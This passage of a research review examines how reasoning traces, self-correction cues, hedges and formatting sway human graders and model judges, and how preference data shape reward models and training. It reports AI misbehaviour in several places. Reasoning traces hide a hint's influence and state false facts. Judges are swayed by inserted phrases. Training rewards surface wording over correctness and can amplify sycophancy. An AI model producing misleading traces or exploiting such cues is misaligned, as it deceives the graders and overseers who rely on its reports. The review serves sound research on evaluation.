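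Participants in all three groups overestimated their own scores, by an average of 1.74 problems with the answer alone, 1.96 with a summary and 2.44 with the full trace. Their estimates barely differed between groups. The gap was widest with full traces because participants who saw them scored lower.

Fernandes and colleagues then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. They tested trust in the AI and its "hedonic appeal", meaning how interesting and exciting people found it. Full traces and summaries raised both, but only appeal predicted overestimation when the analysis included the two together. The researchers take this as a sign of processing fluency, with people mistaking a smooth presentation for their own understanding.

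The indirect effect through appeal was small, at about 0.067 standard deviations, or roughly a seventh of a problem, for each kind of reasoning (95% confidence interval 0.018 to 0.129). Most of the effect of full traces on overestimation remained after accounting for appeal and trust. The overall effect of summaries on overestimation was not significant, so there was little to explain.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. The researchers randomly assigned the displays but not the ratings of appeal, which people gave after finishing the problems. Someone who thought they had done well may have found the chatbot more exciting for that reason. Trust and appeal were closely correlated (0.65), and there was a significant indirect effect through trust when it was the only intermediate variable in the analysis. Excitement is also a doubtful measure of fluency, since a text can be easy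 to read but dull.

### Raw traces and summaries

Longer reasoning didn't clearly persuade people more than shorter reasoning in any of these experiments. Summaries and full traces produced nearly the same trust on the logic problems, and three reasons for a hiring decision persuaded people little more than one reason did. On the exam problems, people accepted 64.5% of answers with the full trace and 58.5% with the summary, a difference within the margin of error.

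Readers find raw traces unpleasant. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) showed 100 people five questions about overlapping events, such as who else someone worked for while holding a certain job. Each question came with a model's answer and its reasoning. Each group of 25 saw one kind of reasoning: raw traces from DeepSeek R1, summaries of those traces, explanations of them, or short traces that the researchers had generated by rule. The rule-generated traces named the time relation in the question, then quoted the relevant fact.

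| Rating (1–5) | Raw trace | Summary | Explanation | Rule-built trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| No major gaps in the reasoning | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

People saw more gaps in the raw traces than in the two-step ones, although the raw traces were far more detailed. They seem to have judged completeness by whether they could follow the argument. Nobody in this experiment had to decide whether an answer was right, so the ratings don't show how the traces would affect acceptance.

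The other experiments suggest that people can accept an answer even when its trace is hard to read. Palod and colleagues found no drop in acceptance when participants saw a raw trace instead of a summary, even though participants called the raw trace helpful less often than any other display. Ease of reading is therefore probably not the main influence on acceptance.

How much effort a trace adds depends on whether the task requires people to read it. Bhambri and colleagues asked participants to rate the trace, so those who skimmed it would have had little basis for a rating. On the logic problems, participants reported almost the same workload with full traces as with the answer alone (45.2 and 43.9 out of 100), perhaps because they could skip most of the text. One participant described the responses as "so incredibly long" that reading them thoroughly would take too much time, and another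 asked the chatbot for a shorter version. A grader who only has to submit a verdict can also skim, and would then see that there is a lot of reasoning without checking much of it.

### Numbered steps, plans and layout

The results so far don't isolate the effect of stepwise phrasing. Adding a reasoning trace to an answer also adds facts, calculations, length, hedges and signs of reconsideration, and any of these could change how people judge the answer. Two further studies come closer to isolating the effect by comparing different ways of presenting the reasoning.

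In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) took 27 problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in six formats and planted an error in some of the solutions. In one task, 50 participants saw a problem in all six formats and had to find the faulty step in each or report that there was none. They also rated how much they would rely on each format and chose a favourite at the end.

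| Format | Chosen as favourite | False alarms on sound reasoning | Planted errors located | Reliance (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 |
| Majority answer from five attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 |
| Series of sub-questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 |
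| Template from earlier problems | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 |

The most popular format, a plan followed by its solution, was one of the worst for checking. People missed or mislocated over 40% of the planted errors and often reported errors that weren't there. People raised the most false alarms with sub-questions, but they also located nearly all the planted errors, so this format may have made them readier to report errors in general. With both formats, people rejected sound reasoning more often than they did with ordinary steps, which is the opposite of what acceptance bias would predict. An elaborate structure can therefore appeal to people without making them accept more of what they read.

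These percentages come from very few judgements. Each participant judged each format only once in this task, and some of the solutions were sound while others were flawed. The difference between 7.7% and 20.8% is probably about three false alarms. Lim and colleagues also acknowledge that length, wording and level of detail varied with the format, because each format needed its own prompt. The direct answer is an awkward baseline because it contains little working in which to plant or find an error.

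In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) kept the reasoning steps the same but changed how they were displayed. Each of 125 participants checked ten solutions to school mathematics problems, either as plain text or in one of three interactive displays. The display closest to plain text showed one step at a time, gave each quantity its own colour and put a summary of the problem alongside. The other two showed the steps as lines of code or as a diagram.

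People detected errors in 73.5% of cases with plain text, 80.6% with a step-by-step display, 82.5% with code and 85.6% with a diagram. They also worked slightly faster with the interactive displays, taking 58 to 60 seconds per solution, compared with about 65 for plain text. Separating the steps may help people catch mistakes, which would lower acceptance of wrong answers.

However, the step controls, colours and summary changed together, so any of them could have produced the improvement. No group saw a solution without steps. The researchers drew the solutions from a pool in which 90% were flawed. If participants saw a similar mixture, someone who called every solution wrong would have been right about 90% of the time. Part of the improvement could therefore have come from participants being more willing to report errors, as with the sub-questions.

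A simple experiment could test stepwise phrasing directly. Graders would see the incorrect coat answer either as it stands or with "Step 1", "Step 2" and "Therefore" in front of its three sentences. They would also see the correct derivation, which divides £80 by 0.8, with or without those labels. Comparing how often graders accept the right and wrong answers in each version would show whether the labels help them check the reasoning or only persuade them.

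The test would need far more people than most of the studies above. If graders accept about 60% of the unlabelled answers and different people judge each version, the researchers would need about 1,500 independent judgements of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point change in acceptance. That is roughly 15 times as many as the exam experiment used to calculate each acceptance rate.

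## What "wait, let me reconsider" does to a judgement

No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether "wait, let me reconsider" makes people more likely to judge an answer correct. Such a test would show graders pairs of answers that differ only in that phrase and ask whether each answer is right. The existing studies of people either changed other things along with the phrase or looked at speech and customer service instead of reasoning. Researchers have tested the phrase on its own only with model judges, and where they placed it limits what the result means.

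### Readers of traces full of rechecking

The user study in *ReTrace* showed each of its 18 participants three traces from DeepSeek-R1, one as raw text and two as interactive visualisations. Checking and refinement made up 65% of the steps in a trace about a school mathematics problem and 88% in one about the dates of a medieval war. Some participants said the repeated self-checks and hesitations had made them more doubtful. Most of the others said their trust had increased, but they linked this to understanding the trace better, often because of the visualisation, so it may have had nothing to do with the self-checks.

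These remarks don't show whether doubt changed anyone's verdict. The questions were so easy that 17 of the 18 participants judged the answer correctly from the raw trace, and nobody saw a trace without the self-checks. People's estimates of how much of a raw trace was checking were also typically off by about 15 percentage points. Graders may therefore react to a few self-checks they happen to notice, regardless of how much checking the trace contains.

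A second study suggests that people prefer reasoning that includes a recheck. In *Long Listening Thoughts*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) built training data for models that answer questions about audio clips. They took short, correct reasoning traces and had a language model continue each one after a cue such as "Wait", "Hmm" or "Let me listen again". Twelve graduate students then compared 48 of the short traces with their continuations, with two students judging each pair. The students preferred the continuation in 65% of judgements.

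The continuations added new details about the audio as well as a cue, so the students may have been responding to the details. The continuation always appeared on the right of the screen, and the students couldn't declare a tie. The screen also marked the correct answer, so nobody had to judge correctness. After the students set aside questions they considered unanswerable, about 84 judgements remained, so the 65% has a margin of error of at least 10 points.

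Two students who judged the same pair agreed only 50% of the time. If each had picked the continuation at random 65% of the time, they would have agreed in 54.5% of cases (0.65² + 0.35²), so the students had no shared view of which continuations were improvements. Their overall preference for continuations could still be real, since a general liking for longer text, or for whatever is on the right, would produce one without agreement about particular pairs. The students preferred the continuations overall even though they reported invented sounds in 19% of them, compared with 13% of the short traces.

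### Speakers and chatbots that correct themselves

Speech researchers divide a self-correction into the original words, an editing term such as "I mean", and the replacement. A model that writes "wait" and then confirms its answer produces an editing term with no replacement.

In speech, hesitation usually counts against the speaker. PsyPost's *Confident gestures fail to mask the uncertainty signaled by speech disfluencies* describes an experiment in which people rated an actress as less knowledgeable when her speech was disfluent, and her hand gestures made no difference. The article counts both "um" and self-corrections as signs of uncertainty, so it's unclear how much of the effect came from the self-corrections. *Pardon my disfluency* (Kirkland, Gustafson and Székely, 2023) also describes disfluencies as harming listeners' opinions of the speaker, although they are a normal part of spontaneous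 speech. The researchers used synthetic speech, which lets an experimenter add a pause or a repetition without re-recording the speaker.

Written corrections can have the opposite effect, at least when the mistake is a typing error. In *Imperfectly Human*, Bluvstein, Zhao and Barasch (2024) had 385 people chat with a scripted chatbot. In one version, the chatbot made two typing errors early on and corrected each straight away. The rest of the script was the same, so this comparison is closer to a content-matched pair than either study of reasoning traces. In another experiment, 301 people saw a screenshot of a greeting from a customer service agent, who in one version typed "esle" and corrected it to "else".

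| Rating (1–7) | No typing error | Corrected typing error |
|---|---|---|
| Angela seemed human | 3.27 | 3.99 |
| Angela seemed helpful | 4.70 | 4.91 (not significant) |
| Agent in the screenshot seemed human | 2.73 | 5.15 |
| Agent in the screenshot seemed helpful | 4.02 | 5.12 |

The correction influenced people much more in the screenshot, perhaps because they had only one message to judge from. Bluvstein and colleagues offer another explanation for the weak result with Angela, which is that she asked personal questions and had no problem to solve, so helpfulness hardly applied.

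Across the full set of experiments, people also rated agents who corrected a typing error as more human and more helpful than agents who left one uncorrected. The effect on apparent humanness was smaller, but remained, when people knew whether they were talking to a chatbot or a person. This matters for graders, who normally know that a model wrote the answer. However, none of these ratings measured correctness, and fixing a typo such as a misspelled "else" doesn't affect whether a claim is true.

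The 403 participants in a pilot study did not foresee the benefit. They predicted that customers would be less interested in dealing with an agent who made and corrected typing errors (3.80 out of 7) than with one who made none (5.76). Graders asked whether "wait" would sway them could be just as wrong.

Sen and Lee (2026) studied corrections of fact in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*. They recruited 120 people to chat with Drew, a friendly chatbot that made a false health claim, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later in the session, the correction came from Drew, a webpage or an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry.

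| Source of the correction | Drew's trustworthiness (1–7) | Drew's expertise (1–7) | Fall in belief in the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |
| Webpage | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |

All three corrections changed people's beliefs about equally, but people thought better of Drew, the chatbot, when it corrected itself. Sen and Lee conclude that Drew protected its credibility by doing so. Their experiment can't establish this, because it had no group in which Drew made no mistake and no rating of Drew from before the correction. Self-correction may have left Drew's reputation intact, improved it, or damaged it less than correction by someone else.

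Ratings of expertise rose as much as ratings of trustworthiness, so the benefit went beyond seeming honest, which is the only benefit Quintilian's advice to orators would suggest. One participant wrote, "Knowing he can correct misinformation makes me more confident in Drew". A grader who reasons this way could check a model's remaining steps less carefully after seeing it fix one mistake. Sen and Lee did not test this, since the conversation contained only one false claim and one correction.

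Drew's correction also replaced a false claim with a true one and gave evidence for it, while an empty "wait" does neither. Sen and Lee cite research on robots in which apologies, explanations and promises did not fully restore trust after repeated failures, but visible improvement raised trust above its original level. This suggests that people can tell whether a problem has really been fixed when they can see the results, but a grader who can't follow the mathematics may not be able to tell.

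The findings about speech and chatbots conflict less than they appear to, because the comparisons differ. The actress was compared with a fluent version of herself, whereas Drew was compared with a chatbot that others had to correct. A raw trace with dozens of false starts may seem more like hesitant speech, while a finished answer with one clear correction may seem more like Drew.

### Where the phrase stood in the test on model judges

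Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, gave model judges pairs of responses and asked which was better. In one test, they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two responses. They used 100 pairs from each of four preference datasets, covering general tasks, academic questions, Python programming and factual accuracy.

They had already noticed that some judges favoured whichever response came second. The table shows their results without the phrase on Emerton-DPO, the general-task dataset. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming the better response came first as often as second. A judge with no preference for either position would score 50%.

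| Judge | Accuracy, better response first | Accuracy, better response second | Chose the second response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39% | 93% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 85% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70b | 61% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 70% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90% | 65% | 38% |

Wang and colleagues suspected that the judges treated the first response as a reasoning step and the second as the conclusion. If so, the phrase should make the judges favour the second response more, raising accuracy when that response is better and lowering it when it is worse. They report this pattern in judges from the DeepSeek family and call the effect "superficial reflection bias". They show the change in accuracy only in a chart. They also don't describe a test with a neutral phrase in the same place, so another interruption might have had a similar effect.

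Training on reasoning traces can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, had the strongest preference for the second response. Wang and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's models share training data. The Llama models fit their account better, because Llama 3.3 favoured the first response, while R1-70b, a version of Llama trained on R1's output, slightly favoured the second.

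The phrase stood between the two responses and was part of neither, so a judge may have read everything as one train of thought, in which someone gives an answer, reconsiders and gives a better one. The experiment therefore shows that the phrase can make a judge more likely to choose the later response, but not that a judge prefers a response containing the phrase. Testing that would require putting the phrase inside one of the responses and showing that response first half the time.

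Generic reasoning openers, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step", can also mislead model judges.

Wang and colleagues tried three remedies for bias, each added to the judge's instructions. The first was a list of warnings, such as to ignore popular opinion and pay equal attention to every option. The second gave five worked examples of unbiased judging for each kind of bias. The third asked the judge in general terms to reflect on its reasoning and correct any bias it found. They tested these remedies on four other biases but not on the inserted phrase. The table shows average accuracy across the five judges on the dataset about factual accuracy.

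| Test | No remedy | Warnings | Worked examples | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim that most people prefer the worse response | 47% | 66% | 74% | 57% |
| Better response first | 70% | 68% | 65% | 69% |
| Better response second | 74% | 74% | 69% | 78% |

The remedies helped most against false claims about popular opinion. They did little against position bias, which is the closest of the four to superficial reflection bias, and self-reflection widened the gap between the two positions from 4 points to 9. So there is no good reason to expect these instructions to cancel the phrase's effect, though developers can also train judges to resist such cues.

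None of these results can predict how people would react. A model judge receives both responses and the phrase as one text, while a human annotator usually sees two separate boxes. Wang and colleagues' explanation also depends on the judges' training data, which has no close equivalent in people. Even the models differed, with GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 favouring the first response on the same dataset. De Neys and Raoelison found that people and language models both prefer slow thinkers, but they could establish this only by testing both.

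### A direct test with human graders

Researchers could settle the question by showing graders correct and wrong solutions in three versions: with no cue, with an empty cue, and with a real correction. For the coat problem, only the middle of each solution would change.

| Version | Wrong solution (adds 20%) | Correct solution (divides by 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 80 × 1.2 = 96. To state it again: 80 × 1.2 is 96. | 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100. To state it again: 80 ÷ 0.8 is 100. |
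| Empty cue | 80 × 1.2 = 96. Wait, let me reconsider: 80 × 1.2 is 96. | 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100. Wait, let me reconsider: 80 ÷ 0.8 is 100. |
| Real correction | 80 × 1.2 = 98. Wait, let me reconsider: 80 × 1.2 is 96. | 80 ÷ 0.8 = 90. Wait, let me reconsider: 80 ÷ 0.8 is 100. |

All three versions have the same number of words and state the calculation twice, so neither length nor repetition can explain a difference between them. In the wrong solution, the real correction fixes a multiplication slip but leaves the faulty method unchanged. This would test whether seeing one mistake repaired makes graders miss another. The version with the real correction also contains a slip that the others lack. A fourth version could make the same repair without announcing it, to separate the phrase's effect from the repair's.

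The comparison between no cue and an empty cue matters most, because a cue usually doesn't change whether the answer is right. Kim and colleagues trained a model on audio questions and could classify 1,132 of its responses that contained a cue. The answer was right both before and after the cue in 59% of them, and wrong both times in 27%. Researchers who want to use natural traces could sort them with the rule in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, which counts a shift in reasoning only if the trace contains both an explicit cue and a material revision, such as a new method or a corrected hypothesis. Traces with a cue but no revision would serve as the empty-cue examples.

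Each grader should see each problem only once and judge equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions. Payment should depend on accuracy, as it did in the exam study by Palod and colleagues. If accepting a wrong answer reduces pay as much as rejecting a correct one, and half the answers are correct, graders have no financial reason to favor accepting or rejecting answers.

The analysis would calculate d′ and c for each version. The acceptance rates for full traces are from Palod and colleagues and are a plausible starting point. The other rows below are invented.

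| Possible result | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 75% | 54% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Cue makes all answers more acceptable | 80% | 59% | 0.61 | −0.53 |
| Cue hides errors | 75% | 59% | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| Cue prompts graders to check | 75% | 49% | 0.70 | −0.32 |

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 54% to 59% in the acceptance of wrong answers, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of judgements needed for each version is roughly

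n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.54 × 0.46 + 0.59 × 0.41) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,540.

If each grader judged 12 solutions, two of each of the six kinds, they would judge two wrong answers per version, so the experiment would need about 770 graders.

This calculation treats every judgement as independent and assumes that the cue has the same effect on every problem. If the effect instead varied between problems with a standard deviation of 5 points, an experiment with only 12 problems would need nearly three times as many graders for its result to apply to other problems. With 60 problems, of which each grader saw 12, it would need only about 15% more graders than first calculated, or roughly 890. At the pace of the study by Palod and colleagues, which allowed about 20 minutes for eight problems, that would take around 450 hours of grading.

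Even with 1,540 judgements of wrong answers and 1,540 of correct ones for each version, the experiment would measure the change in c more precisely than the change in d′. The change in c would have a margin of error of about 0.07, small enough to detect the shift from −0.39 to −0.53 expected if the cue made graders more likely to accept all answers. The change in d′ would have a margin of about 0.13. If the cue only made graders accept more wrong answers, d′ would fall by about that much, and the experiment would miss it roughly half the time. Detecting the fall with 80% probability would take about twice as many graders.

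## What human preference data reward and what training does with it

In most of the experiments so far, people's judgements had no effect beyond the experiment, but developers also collect judgements as preference data to train models. A slight bias for or against a phrase in graders' choices can then pass into a reward model, and from there into the model trained with it. Researchers have looked for a penalty on hedges at all three stages, and found a small one in graders' choices and what looks like a much larger one in a reward model.

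### How a phrase can earn a reward

In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that graders choose response A over response B depends on the gap between their scores:

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B).

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, and σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x) converts the difference between them into a probability. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 points gives it 88%.

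Developers train the reward model to produce scores that make the graders' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. The training data record which response won but not why, so the model can learn to reward anything that distinguishes winners from losers.

Suppose graders compare the plain wrong answer to the coat problem with a version that adds an empty second look, and they choose the longer version 60 times out of 100. The best-fitting score difference is ln(60 ÷ 40), or about 0.41. Both answers make the same claims and the same mistake, so the second look alone accounts for the difference.

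Now suppose many graders can't do percentages, and choose a plain correct answer over a plain wrong one only 55% of the time. The correct answer's score is then higher by ln(55 ÷ 45), or about 0.20. A model trained on these scores would raise its score twice as much by adding the second look as by fixing the mistake.

Real responses usually differ in several ways at once. If careful wording tends to accompany good answers, a reward model may learn to score careful wording highly, even if no grader cared about it.

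### Hedges in chosen and rejected texts

Zhou and colleagues searched four preference datasets for hedges and boosters. The datasets included summaries, answers to questions, and Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless dialogues. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that graders rejected and 4.47% of those they chose.

Dividing 4.47 by 5.02 gives odds of about 0.89. If hedges in the two responses were unrelated, this means graders chose the hedged response roughly 47 times out of 100 when the other had no hedge. That corresponds to a penalty of about 0.12 points in the Bradley–Terry model.

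Such a small leaning would be invisible in one annotator's work but clear in a large dataset. Among 100,000 comparisons with these rates, about 9,000 would have a hedge in only one response. The hedged response would lose about 4,800 and win about 4,250. That gap of 550 is almost six times what chance would typically produce.

Graders did not favour boosters, which were also slightly more common in rejected texts than in chosen ones (2.95% against 2.72%). In direct comparisons, graders chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with boosters. They chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with boosters. Zhou and colleagues conclude that annotators are biased against uncertainty rather than in favour of certainty.

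These three comparisons don't fit on a single scale. If plain texts beat both other kinds by the same margin, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that hedges and boosters will do about equally well against each other, but boosters won. The texts in each comparison also differed in content, which may explain the mismatch.

Differences in content could explain the penalty on hedges too. Hedged answers were wrong more often in Zhou and colleagues' tests of language models. If the same was true of the hedged texts that graders saw, graders who judged only the facts would also have rejected those texts more often.

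The penalty is far smaller than the one in the same researchers' reliance experiment, but participants in that experiment saw only the opening words of a response. Annotators see whole responses, so a single "probably" is one of many things that can affect their ratings.

### Which features predict choices in seven datasets

Searching for a list of words can find only effects that researchers already suspect. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead derived features from the data. They converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the difference between the two lists in each pair. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks these differences into a small number of recurring features. A language model described each feature in words, and the researchers kept only descriptions that matched the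 feature on new examples.

Finally, they estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning, adjusting for length. The table shows these effects, in percentage points, for the features closest to hedging and structure. A figure of −14 means that the response with more of the feature wins about 43% of the time and the other response about 57%.

| Dataset | Hedging or definiteness | Effect | Structure or explanation | Effect |
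|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's dialogues) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | Verbose, detailed response | +2 |
| LMArena (public votes on chatbots) | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| PRISM (talks about values) | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 | No lists or step-by-step instructions | +5 |
| Community Alignment (talks about values) | Says the answer depends on the person | +1 | Prose instead of lists | −48 |
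| Reddit (replies to posts) | Gives a definitive answer | +8 | Long explanation or anecdote | +29 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | Definitive instead of hedging or refusing | +9 | Prose without numbered lists | −12 |
| Tulu 3 (a mixture used in training) | None listed | | Structured, with lists or steps | +27 |

Graders seem to dislike hedges mainly when the hedge replaces an answer. The features with the largest penalties combine uncertainty with deflection, disclaimers or a failure to answer. The penalty disappears for features that describe qualified advice without a refusal. Saying that the answer depends on the person had almost no effect in Community Alignment. A second feature in PKU-SafeRLHF, tentative language instead of direct statements, had an effect of +3, which may be due to chance.

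PRISM's annotators also disliked responses that asserted definitive opinions. These lost 8 points, close to the 10 points lost by responses that expressed uncertainty instead of answering. The topics included abortion and religion, on which a confident verdict may seem partisan. A reward model trained on PRISM could therefore score certainty differently from one trained on Reddit data, and developers often mix datasets.

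Structure had a more consistent effect, and annotators usually preferred responses with lists and headings. One annotator in Community Alignment said the list format made a planned cycling route easier to read and understand, which fits the idea that people reward ease of reading. But preferences varied more on structure than on any other feature in the dataset, and Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs.

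Most of this evidence concerns advice and opinion. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because correctness might dominate people's preferences on them. Their results therefore can't show whether numbered steps make a wrong derivation more acceptable. The features they list don't include self-correction, so the data also can't show how people respond to phrases such as "wait, let me reconsider".

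The feature descriptions are only a rough guide to what graders responded to. In the Reddit data, a feature described as a long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote had an effect of +29, while one described as detailed responses with explanations had an effect of −10. The features also predict choices much better in some datasets than in others. They captured 93% of a reward model's improvement over guessing in LMArena but only 30% in HH-RLHF, with the reward model trained on the same data in each case. The effects are also correlations, though a reward model can learn from a correlation whether or not it reflects a cause.

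### How much annotators read

A marker can influence a choice only if the annotator reads it. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) recorded what 300 people read while they compared pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The study blurred the text until participants moved the mouse over it. Three people compared each of the 1,000 pairs, and participants earned $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons.

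Participants skipped more words towards the end of a response, and often seem to have decided partway through. They skipped an average of 22 words in the response they rejected and 16 in the one they chose, although the rejected responses were slightly shorter. Annotators are therefore more likely to read an opening "I'm not sure" than a correction in the last paragraph. That opening may even lead them to stop reading before the answer becomes more definite.

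People reread a section in 54% of comparisons, most often in the response they went on to choose. de Langis and colleagues suggest that they were confirming a choice instead of looking for faults in it. The method slows reading, so annotators using an ordinary screen may behave differently.

The participants agreed with one another only modestly, scoring 0.25 on an index where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Their choices matched the labels in the original dataset 59% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

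### Choices without a settled preference

Low agreement could mean that annotators want different things. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that some annotators have no settled preference to report. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. People also form preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Two people may also interpret a word such as "helpful" differently.

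Ghafouri and colleagues tested for this by looking for people who had rated the same or similar material more than once on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs of ratings (20%). One annotator rated an identical exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In it, a model answered "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help. Another annotator rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 and then 54. The researchers suggest that the reply can seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the reader has in mind.

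They examined 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges and judged that 25 reflected no real preference and 14 reflected a preference constructed on the spot. They attributed four to measurement errors, such as careless reading, and one to a real but unsettled attitude. These classifications are interpretations of the scores, and a distracted annotator could produce many of the same patterns.

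The wording of a question also mattered. In PluriHarms, a second dataset, people rated how harmful various requests were. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests, because consistent annotators tended to give higher ratings. They take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the data. The scale may explain part of the pattern, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

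Neither dataset tests deliberation markers, and the researchers accept that many comparisons between clearly better and worse responses reflect stable preferences. An answer's correctness doesn't depend on anyone's preference, but graders who can't check it still have to choose between responses.

A reward model learns different things from the unsettled choices depending on how graders made them. Undecided graders who choose at random pull every comparison towards 50%, which makes real differences look smaller, while those who choose by wording add a bias. The 47-to-53 split against hedges could come from every grader disliking hedges a little, or from 6% of choices always going against the hedge while the other 94% divide evenly.

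Wording could then strongly affect a few choices, probably those where graders are least able to check the answer. An average over the whole dataset would hide this effect.

### A reward model's larger penalty

Zhou and colleagues next tested a reward model trained on the preference datasets they had searched. It came from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. They gave it questions such as "What is the capital of X?" with the same kind of opening words that people had seen in the reliance experiment.

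| Opening words | People relied on the AI | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 86.3% | 4.03 |
| Booster | 89.4% | 0.82 |
| Hedge | 9.5% | −1.86 |

If these scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.9-point gap means a plain opening should beat a hedged one about 360 times for every loss. That gap is nearly 50 times the 0.12 points that would explain the choices in the datasets.

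The short test responses probably explain much of this difference. "I think it's" stops before naming a capital city, and few responses in the training data can have looked like that. A reward model may treat a hedge with no answer after it as a failure to answer, which graders penalise in ordinary responses. People also reacted strongly to the same fragments, though they knew the experiment had withheld the answer.

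The scores for boosters are another reason for caution. The reward model scored boosters 3.2 points lower than plain openings, which is more than half of the 5.9-point gap. Yet boosters express no doubt, and people relied on them slightly more than on plain statements. Something other than certainty must have contributed to the gap, perhaps how natural each fragment looked as a response.

The test therefore supports the claim that this reward model ranks hedges lowest, at least in fragments, but it doesn't measure the penalty for hedging in a complete answer. To measure that, researchers would need to ask for the capital of Mauritania, for example, and compare the scores for "It's Nouakchott" and "I think it's Nouakchott". Scoring a wrong capital in the same two forms would show whether the penalty is large enough that an unhedged wrong answer scores higher than a hedged correct one.

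### A model judge and visible wavering

Reward models may also discourage reasoning that openly changes direction. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. They kept the cases where the hint changed a reasoning model's answer. Some traces from these cases mentioned the hint's influence and others did not.

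In one example, the question was which ancient culture built temple mounds. A trace that acknowledged the hint described the Mississippian culture as seemingly the best fit, then cited respect for the professor's choice and gave Hohokam as the answer. Another trace, which hid the hint's influence, falsely stated that the Hohokam built the mounds.

The researchers had no access to developers' reward models, so they asked GPT-4o to score the responses from 0 to 10 on how well they followed instructions. They compared traces that gave the same final answer to the same question. Excluding ties, the trace that hid the influence scored higher in from 63% of comparisons for Gemini to 71% for the Qwen model. In a Bradley–Terry model, those win rates correspond to differences of about 0.5 and 0.9 in log-odds.

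This doesn't show that GPT-4o penalised honesty itself, because a trace that presents one answer as the most plausible and then gives another is contradictory, and a judge can reasonably mark that down. Some of the hints also came with an instruction not to be biased by them, so a trace that acknowledged a hint's influence showed that the instruction had been broken. The preference remained when hints had no such instruction, including the professor's opinion.

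Length may have contributed too. Always picking the shorter response would have favored the trace that hid the influence 69% of the time for Gemini, 73% for DeepSeek and 82% for Qwen.

Chua and Evans suggest that users may prefer simple responses to the backtracking and apparent confusion of reasoning models. They did not test this with people, and their experiment didn't separate the effect of the wavering from that of the admission. If human graders do prefer simple responses, training on their choices would make backtracking rarer. Training that rewards only correct final answers would give both traces the same reward, and it can teach models to write "wait".

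### From reward to wording

Even a small reward can have a large effect on a trained model, depending on how hard the training pushes. Developers normally reward a model for high scores but penalise it for straying too far from its original behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, an analysis of why models come to endorse users' false beliefs, uses the symbol β for the strength of the push towards reward. For two possible responses to the same prompt, the ideal result of this training is

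odds after training = odds before × e^(β × difference in reward).

Suppose a model starts out hedging in half of its answers, hedged and unhedged versions are otherwise equally good, and hedging lowers an answer's score by 0.12 points. After training with β = 1, the model would hedge in 47% of its answers, the same share as in the graders' choices. With β = 5 the share would fall to 35%, and with β = 10 to 23%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats β as a training setting, so two developers with identical preference data could produce models that hedge at very different rates.

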